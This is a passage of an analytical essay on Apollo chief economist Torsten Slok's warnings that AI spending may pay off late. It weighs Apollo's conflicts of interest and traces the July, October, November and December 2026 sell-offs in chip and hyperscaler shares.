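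### Analysts and companies that defended AI shares

By mid-July, the SOX, an index of large chip companies' shares, had fallen more than a fifth from its June peak. A report that Meta planned to rent out spare computing power triggered the fall, according to Emerging Europe's *Memory loss*. The analysts who defended chip shares were responding to that fall, not to Slok's warning.

On July 20 Joseph Moore of Morgan Stanley called the rout a buying opportunity and said he expected the memory used in data centers to remain in short supply into 2027. Bank of America thought the shares could rise by two-thirds, which would take a share that had fallen by a fifth to about a third above its old peak. There was a recent precedent for a rebound. Earlier in 2026, a cautious update from the chip maker Broadcom had wiped more than $1 trillion from the sector, and prices recovered within weeks.

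A shortage is a good reason to expect high profits at memory makers while it lasts. It doesn't resolve Slok's concern, because the buyers are mostly companies building data centers, and he doubts whether their customers will earn enough from AI to keep paying. Moore's forecast extends only into 2027, whereas Slok's bad case lasts until 2031, so memory makers could earn excellent profits for a year and then lose their orders. Michael Burry, who became famous for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crisis, was less confident even about the near term, and by July he was betting against Micron.

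The closest an AI company came to replying was on August 10, when NVIDIA (2026) announced plans with Apollo and five other financial firms to raise more than $500 billion from outside investors for AI computing. Nvidia's Jensen Huang said that "in AI, compute is revenue", but that is true only if customers pay enough for what the chips produce to cover the cost.

Huang argued more specifically that the chips can move from one customer to another and that software updates extend their useful life. A longer life would reduce the loss if customers came late. In the earlier example of chips that cost 100 and wait two years for customers, two extra years of useful life would cut the loss from 38 to 6. Moving chips between customers protects a lender when one customer fails, but not when demand is weak everywhere. Nvidia also has an interest in persuading lenders that its chips last, since lenders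 will then finance more of them.

### What Apollo has at stake

Apollo's president, Jim Zelter, said in the same announcement that computing power would "drive significant long-term economic growth and productivity gains". A day earlier, Slok had written that the buyers of AI were still waiting for the payoff. The two statements are compatible because Zelter was referring to the long term, but Apollo was raising money for the build-out while Slok, its chief economist, questioned who would pay for it.

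The firm's commitments to AI are large:

- **Data centers.** In 2025 Apollo's funds bought the developer Stream Data Centers. Apollo (2025) put its funds' investment in "next-generation infrastructure" since 2022 at over $40 billion, which includes renewable energy and digital platforms as well as computing.
- **Chips for xAI.** In January 2026 Apollo (2026) announced $3.5 billion of financing toward a $5.4 billion purchase of equipment for Elon Musk's AI company. Other investors put in $1.9 billion, according to a fund document from State Street, and SpaceX, which has since bought xAI, guarantees the five-year lease.
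- **Computing for Anthropic.** On June 9, three weeks before Slok's note, Apollo (2026) announced that it was leading a $35 billion financing for a Broadcom platform, initially to expand Anthropic's capacity. An Apollo partner called AI computing "one of the most compelling new asset classes in finance".

The agreements with Nvidia were still preliminary in August, but by November Campbell's *Apollo Is Vastly Outspending the Neoclouds on AI Chips* described Apollo as a big new player in the AI race. Neoclouds are specialized cloud companies that rent out AI chips.

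These amounts are substantial but small relative to the roughly $1.05 trillion Apollo managed at the end of June. Even the whole Anthropic financing, which Apollo shares with Blackstone and several banks, would equal only about 3% of that total.

Apollo also sells alternatives to listed shares. In 2022 it launched a $15 billion fund of private investments designed to replace them (Bloomberg Law, *Apollo Debuts $15 Billion Equity Fund for High Net-Worth Clients*, 2022). Apollo's *Beyond Beta* cites the stock market's growing concentration as one reason to switch, and Slok also criticizes the concentration of the S&P 500. O'Mara (2025) argued in *Beyond 60/40* that high share valuations made it an attractive time to buy private assets.

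Slok has taken part in this work. He hosted an Apollo podcast on the idea, *Can Alternatives Replace Public Equity?* (Sløk, 2023). Apollo's *Private Equity*, a sales guide that describes public markets as "near all-time highs", lists "Apollo Chief Economist" as a source for its figures on returns. On November 20, 2026, Slok wrote that high interest rates made high-quality credit, which Apollo also sells, more attractive.

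The interests don't all favor the same message:

| Apollo's business | What helps it | Likely effect of Slok's warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Existing loans to AI projects | Borrowers keep their customers and can raise more money | Harmful |
| New loans to AI projects | Borrowers have few other lenders and accept higher rates | Helpful, if others withdraw but demand for AI holds up |
| Data centers | Tenants want more space and pay higher rents | Harmful |
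| Funds sold in place of shares | Savers think shares are too expensive | Helpful |

An extra percentage point of interest on a $3.5 billion loan would bring in $35 million a year, but a default could cost far more. Apollo's first claim on the equipment offers some protection, because the xAI chips could lose about 35% of their purchase price before they were worth less than the original loan. If the chips lost more than that, the lenders would depend on the lease payments and SpaceX's guarantee.

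A wish to promote Apollo's products would explain some of what Slok wrote but not all of it. Apollo benefits most from the message that AI shares are risky and well-secured AI loans are safe. Slok published something close to this on June 30, when he warned about shares in his note and gave a more reassuring account of private lenders in his paper for the European Central Bank's forum. His October notes fit Apollo's interests less well. If AI has a "core economic flaw" and venture capital pays for much of its use, Anthropic may not be able to pay for the computing that Apollo helped finance.

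The June note carries a standard disclaimer that its opinions don't necessarily reflect Apollo's, but this doesn't remove the conflict of interest. A conflict can affect which chart an economist publishes, where the chart starts and how strongly he words the conclusion, which is a good reason to check those choices. The profits that insurers and retailers reported are the same regardless of Slok's employer, and anyone with access to Bloomberg and Macrobond, the sources of his margin data, can repeat the comparison. The weaknesses in his case, such as a starting point in a bad year for the Magnificent Seven, would be just as serious if he worked for a university. Researchers without Apollo's interests, such as Yotzov and colleagues in their survey of executives, have also found little benefit from AI so far.

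Those who defended AI shares also had interests at stake. Morgan Stanley was Broadcom's lead adviser on the June financing and, with Bank of America, helped place part of it with investors. Six weeks later, analysts at the two banks were predicting gains for chip shares. The fees Morgan Stanley earned aren't evidence that Moore was wrong about memory, and memory prices in 2027 will be a much better test of the forecast.

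## What markets did and what Slok said afterwards

AI shares fell sharply twice in the second half of 2026. The July losses were mostly among chip makers, and several of the reported causes were unrelated to when AI would pay off. The second fall began in October and also hit the hyperscalers. It looks more like the repricing Slok had warned of, though a scandal at Nvidia and high interest rates contributed to it. Slok sounded more hopeful by November, but his forecast had hardly changed.

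### Chip shares in July

The SOX, an index of large chip makers, reached its record on June 22, eight days before Slok's note, and gained more than 80% over the first half of the year. It then lost about 12% over July 1 and 2, as The Next Web reported in *The AI chip trade cracked this week* (2026). The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, closed at a record 52,900 on July 2. Investors were moving money from chip makers to software companies such as ServiceNow and Palantir.

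Vlastelica (2026) reports in *Wall Street’s favorite bet comes undone as chips whipsaw market* that the SOX fell 21% in July, its worst month since October 2008, and that its companies lost $2.2 trillion in market value. Intel lost 35% and Micron 29%. Sandisk, which makes memory for storing data, lost almost half its value after rising 858% in the first half of the year. Nvidia and Broadcom rose in July but remained below their June 22 levels. The index was still roughly 40% higher than at the start of the year (1.8 × 0.79 ≈ 1.42).

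There is no evidence that Slok's note moved prices. The SOX had been below its peak for a week when he published the note, and Fortune's article appeared on July 6, after the two-day drop. The Next Web linked the selling to reports that the Korean memory maker SK Hynix was slowing its expansion, and did not mention Slok.

### Whether this was the repricing Slok described

Investors' doubt about capital spending best matches Slok's argument. In late July Alphabet reported the largest quarterly profit in corporate history, and its cloud revenue rose 82%. But its shares had their worst day of the year up to then because it had raised its planned 2026 spending to as much as $205 billion, Roytburg (2026) reported in *‘A lot of panic around the AI investment’*. Moody's wrote that the ultimate return on the hyperscalers' spending "is unclear". Apple, which had largely stayed out of the spending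 race, was briefly worth $5 trillion that month, according to Semafor's *Chip firms lead tech stocks rout despite blockbuster earnings* (2026).

Cheap Chinese models were another reported cause. Axios' *Investors cool on red-hot chip stocks* named Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 as a threat to American companies' pricing power. This threat fits Slok's warning about token prices but not his argument about slow adoption.

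The memory-chip cycle doesn't fit at all. Memory makers tend to build too many factories when prices are high, and prices then collapse. The Chinese memory maker CXMT raised $8.6 billion and began trading in Shanghai on July 27, which suggested that more supply was coming. But a glut would hurt memory makers and help their customers by making data centers cheaper to build. The evidence for a glut was also thin. Roytburg found contract prices for the most common type of memory rising 20% to 30% for the third quarter, and analysts generally expected no meaningful new supply until 2028. If SK Hynix was expanding more slowly, memory would stay scarce for longer.

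The fall was worse because many investors owned the same shares, and some had bought them with borrowed money. Situational Awareness, a hedge fund led by Leopold Aschenbrenner, had to sell billions of dollars of technology shares to meet margin calls, in which lenders demand more cash because the shares that secure their loans have lost value. Forced sales like these can turn a small change in expectations into a large fall in prices. Suppose a fund has $100 of its own money, borrows $100 more and buys $200 of shares. If the shares fall 21%, the fund has $158 of shares and $58 of its own money. Whatever its managers think of AI, it has to sell $42 of shares, more than a quarter of what it has left, to get back to one borrowed dollar for each of its own.

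Ohsung Kwon, a strategist at Wells Fargo, offered a way to tell these causes apart. If investors doubted the returns on AI spending, he argued, chip makers and hyperscalers should fall together, because chip makers depend on hyperscalers' orders. In July the correlation between the two groups was −31%, the lowest on record, so they tended to move in opposite directions. Traders had been buying chip makers and selling hyperscalers because they thought expensive chips were shifting the boom's profits from hyperscalers to chip makers. The pattern began to resemble a general doubt about returns only toward the end of the month, when Alphabet and the chip makers were both falling.

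The early rotation into software is also hard to reconcile with Slok's scenario. ServiceNow and Palantir sell to other businesses, so investors who bought their shares were betting that ordinary companies would soon pay for AI.

Chip shares did reprice in the sense that investors expected less growth than before. By Kwon's estimate, their prices after the fall were consistent with earnings growth of 28%, while actual growth was close to 70%. But investors would have reached the same price whether they expected a normal downturn in memory chips or slow adoption of AI by insurers and hospitals.

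### From the October record to the October fall

The market recovered in August and September. The S&P 500 set a record on October 6, as Troise and Veiga (2026) reported in *Bruising sell-off in artificial intelligence stocks continued*, and Nvidia's shares peaked the same day. But during the recovery, the average token price kept falling and the heaviest spenders in Ramp's data cut back, so share prices rose while the evidence on AI revenue increasingly supported Slok's argument. Investors had reasons for optimism, since computing power was scarce and Amazon and Microsoft had just reaffirmed their spending plans. Still, share prices were a poor test of his argument, which they would have seemed to vindicate at the end of July and refute in early October.

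By mid-October AI shares were falling again. Apollo's *Could an AI Reset Expose a Stagflationary Economy?*, published in Slok's newsletter, called the fall "The AI Reset" and described it as investors lowering their expectations for future cash flows. That is almost exactly what Slok had meant in June by a repricing, which he said then would happen if the payoff came late.

The strain was clearest among the weaker borrowers. Ma reported on October 24 that shares in CoreWeave, the largest of the neoclouds, had fallen more than 30% that month. The cost of insuring AI companies' debt also rose. A credit default swap pays out if a company fails to repay its debt, and its yearly cost is quoted in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point, of the sum insured. On October 22, the cost for Meta reached a record 114.79 basis points, or about $115,000 a year to insure $10 million of debt for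 five years. The cost for CoreWeave was 1,145 basis points, or $1.145 million a year.

These prices can be turned into rough probabilities. If lenders get back 40% of their money after a default, the yearly chance of default is about the insurance cost divided by 60%:

| Company | Yearly insurance cost | Implied yearly chance of default | Implied chance over five years |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Meta | 1.15% | 1.9% | 9% |
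| CoreWeave | 11.45% | 19% | 65% |

The true chances are probably lower, because sellers of insurance also charge for bearing the risk. Even so, credit investors thought CoreWeave might well fail, whereas Meta's record reflected growing caution about a company that could still borrow easily. In his July 9 note, Slok had expected the hyperscalers' own debts to become the problem.

High interest rates explain some of this strain. On November 5 Slok wrote about growing stress among companies rated CCC, which are close to default, and attributed it to rates that had stayed high for too long, without mentioning AI.

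The losses reached the hyperscalers on October 29, when Alphabet's shares fell about 12%, their worst day on record, after the company reported that its free cash flow had fallen further below zero. This was much closer to the first step in Slok's July chain than anything that happened in early July. But Microsoft still had positive free cash flow, and SK Hynix easily beat its profit forecasts. *An AI slowdown that takes some air out of the exuberance* (Ma, 2026) reports that some on Wall Street therefore thought investors were sorting winners from losers. The market strategist Ed Yardeni welcomed the pressure because companies that find it harder to raise money are less likely to overbuild. He expected the hyperscalers to keep their access to financing, and that same week Microsoft raised $25 billion from bonds and SpaceX closed a $40 billion debt deal.

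### The November sell-off

Shares fell again in the first week of November. On November 7, Slok pointed out that the American stock market was still worth $5 trillion more than at the start of the year. But between November 16 and 20, companies in the Nasdaq Composite lost over $4 trillion in market value, Croucher (2026) wrote in *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*.

In that week the Nasdaq Composite fell 10.0%, the S&P 500 8.6% and the Dow 8.0%, according to 凤凰网's *美股收盘* (2026). That left the S&P 500 more than 10% below its October record and the Nasdaq 100, an index of the largest companies on the Nasdaq exchange, 20% below its own record. Nvidia's shares lost 23% in the week, even though the company had just reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, more than double that of a year earlier.

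This time the hyperscalers fell with the chip makers. Dean Baker, an economist who had long wanted the AI bubble to burst, put the week's losses at 12.6% for Meta, 10.3% for Google, 7.5% for Microsoft and 7.4% for Amazon in *The AI Bubble* (2026). He had thought that the hyperscalers might escape serious harm because canceling their data centers would save them so much money, but he conceded that Google's fall undermined this view. By Kwon's test, the November sell-off looks far more like doubt about returns than July's did. The test is less decisive when nearly everything falls, however, and the Dow's 8% loss suggests that something besides AI spending was worrying investors.

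Several events could explain the repricing. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned amid a personal scandal, and American regulators were reportedly examining the company's accounting. Candidates who wanted to slow data center construction had won in the midterm elections. Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19 and fell the next day, in a test of what investors would pay for an AI developer. The Federal Reserve was expected to raise interest rates again in December.

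Interest rates can't explain the worst day. On November 20 the S&P 500 fell 3.7% and its technology shares fell 7.1%, but the ten-year government bond yield dropped below 5% at one point as investors looked for safety, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as AI rout deepens* (2026). If fear of higher rates had driven the selling, yields should have risen. Shares in makers of food and household goods gained 0.7%.

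Richard Saperstein of the investment firm Treasury Partners called the sell-off a repricing of AI, citing slower data center construction, scarcer funding and weak growth in technology profits. The technology analyst Dan Ives called it a panic. Ives gets some support from a European Central Bank finding, cited by Croucher, that the hyperscalers' free cash flow had mostly turned negative but their earnings had broadly kept pace with expectations. In Slok's chain of events, both cash flow and earnings would disappoint before share prices fell. Investors may have been anticipating disappointing earnings, rightly or wrongly.

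Stocks soon recovered part of their losses. Nvidia's shares jumped after its board reinstated Huang on November 23, so some of their earlier fall must have been due to his absence rather than demand for chips. The S&P 500 finished the month only about 2.6% lower, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end higher last day of November as tech leads rebound* (2026). It rose again on December 1, when Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026) described AI shares as still recovering, but fell on December 4.

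| Closing level | S&P 500 | Nasdaq Composite | Dow |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| November 20 | 6,910 | 22,618 | 48,147 |
| November 30 | 7,345 | 24,479 | 50,824 |
| December 1 | 7,404 | 24,800 | 50,935 |
| December 4 | 7,297 | 24,186 | 50,760 |

By December 4 the S&P 500 had regained about 60% of what it lost in the week to November 20, but it was still 5% to 9% below its October record.

### OpenAI's missing revenue

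The fall on December 4 is the closest match to Slok's argument. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue, a month's revenue multiplied by 12, was about $50 billion at the end of November. That was roughly unchanged since the end of September (Kiplinger, *Nasdaq Drops 586 Points as Tech Stocks Sink*) and nearly 20% below the company's target (The Brussels Times, *Wall Street ends in the red as tech stocks stumble*, 2026). CoreWeave lost 12.2% that day. Oracle lost 9.5% and fell to its lowest price in more than three years. Oracle had signed a $300 billion data center deal with OpenAI, equal to six years of OpenAI's revenue at the November rate.

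Other common causes of a market decline were largely absent. Newsday's *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026) reported that more shares in the S&P 500 rose than fell, and that bond yields declined after a weak jobs report. It described the underlying worry as whether AI can produce enough "profit and productivity" to justify the investment, which is Slok's question. Nvidia is a partial exception, because its 7.8% loss also followed news that it was delaying a quarterly financial report.

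Even here the match is incomplete. Anthropic's shares rose 4.1%, but if hospitals and banks were giving up on AI, Anthropic should have suffered too. The technology analyst Luke Lango thought that demand had probably shifted between AI developers rather than collapsed. OpenAI had also cut its prices steeply during the summer, so its customers could have been using many more tokens for the same money. Flat revenue at one company fits Slok's warning about cheap tokens better than his argument about slow adoption.

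### Slok's view in the autumn

Slok's most pessimistic statements came just before his most hopeful ones. On October 20 he wrote about higher revenue, profits or savings from AI, "Maybe that will come in the future. Maybe not." Four days later he published the note about "zero financial payoff". On October 30 he gave an interview to Barron's Streetwise, a podcast hosted by Jack Hough. According to *Lessons from Torsten Slok*, a collection of quotations from the interview, he said that companies in the S&P 493 were spending a lot on AI and "we should ultimately expect to see that investment payoff". He added, "I do expect that it will come in some form", but he didn't know how steep the takeoff would be.

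Slok changed his prediction from "maybe not" to "I do expect" without citing new evidence. But "in some form" is so loose that almost any outcome would satisfy it. A gain of 0.07 percentage points a year would count, and so would a benefit that goes entirely to customers, but neither would support the AI companies' share prices.

In the same interview, Slok said the stock market was not sensitive to interest rates because it was "all growth". In standard valuation models, growth shares are more sensitive to rates than other shares. He may have meant that profits were growing fast enough to outweigh higher rates. If he was right, high rates were a minor cause of the autumn sell-off and doubts about AI were a larger one.

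His notes in November were mixed. On the 9th he wrote that something was broken in the market because companies with losses kept outperforming companies with profits. That fits poorly with his "AI Reset", because investors who value distant cash flows less should mark down unprofitable companies most. In the middle of the month, Apollo's *Strong Growth, Rising Prices and a Fed Behind the Curve* reported that the AI spending boom was continuing, and Apollo's *The AI Entrepreneurship Boom* argued that AI was making it much easier to start a business.

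On November 20, the day of the largest fall, EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* reported Slok's new estimate of the build-out's contribution to growth. The estimate is far larger than Jason Furman's, perhaps because Slok did not subtract imported equipment. It measures the effect of building data centers, not of using them, so Slok could consistently hold that AI was driving growth and that its users had gained nothing yet.

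He took that position on Laurence Kotlikoff's podcast, released on November 23. By Kotlikoff's account, Slok was cautiously optimistic and, on balance, much more hopeful than his host. That comparison doesn't imply much optimism, since Kotlikoff had devoted an episode three weeks earlier to a "spectacular" AI-fueled stock market crash. Slok also said that there was still no sign of AI in aggregate productivity or employment, and that AI would need to deliver major productivity gains to justify even the money already spent.

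Most of this is a change of tone. In June Slok already thought that AI would pay off at an unknown date. In November he still expected a payoff, saw none in the data and gave no date or probability. In October he doubted whether much of the gain would ever arrive, which would have been a new forecast if he had kept to it. He did change how he described the market. In June he presented a repricing as a risk, and by October he thought it was already happening.
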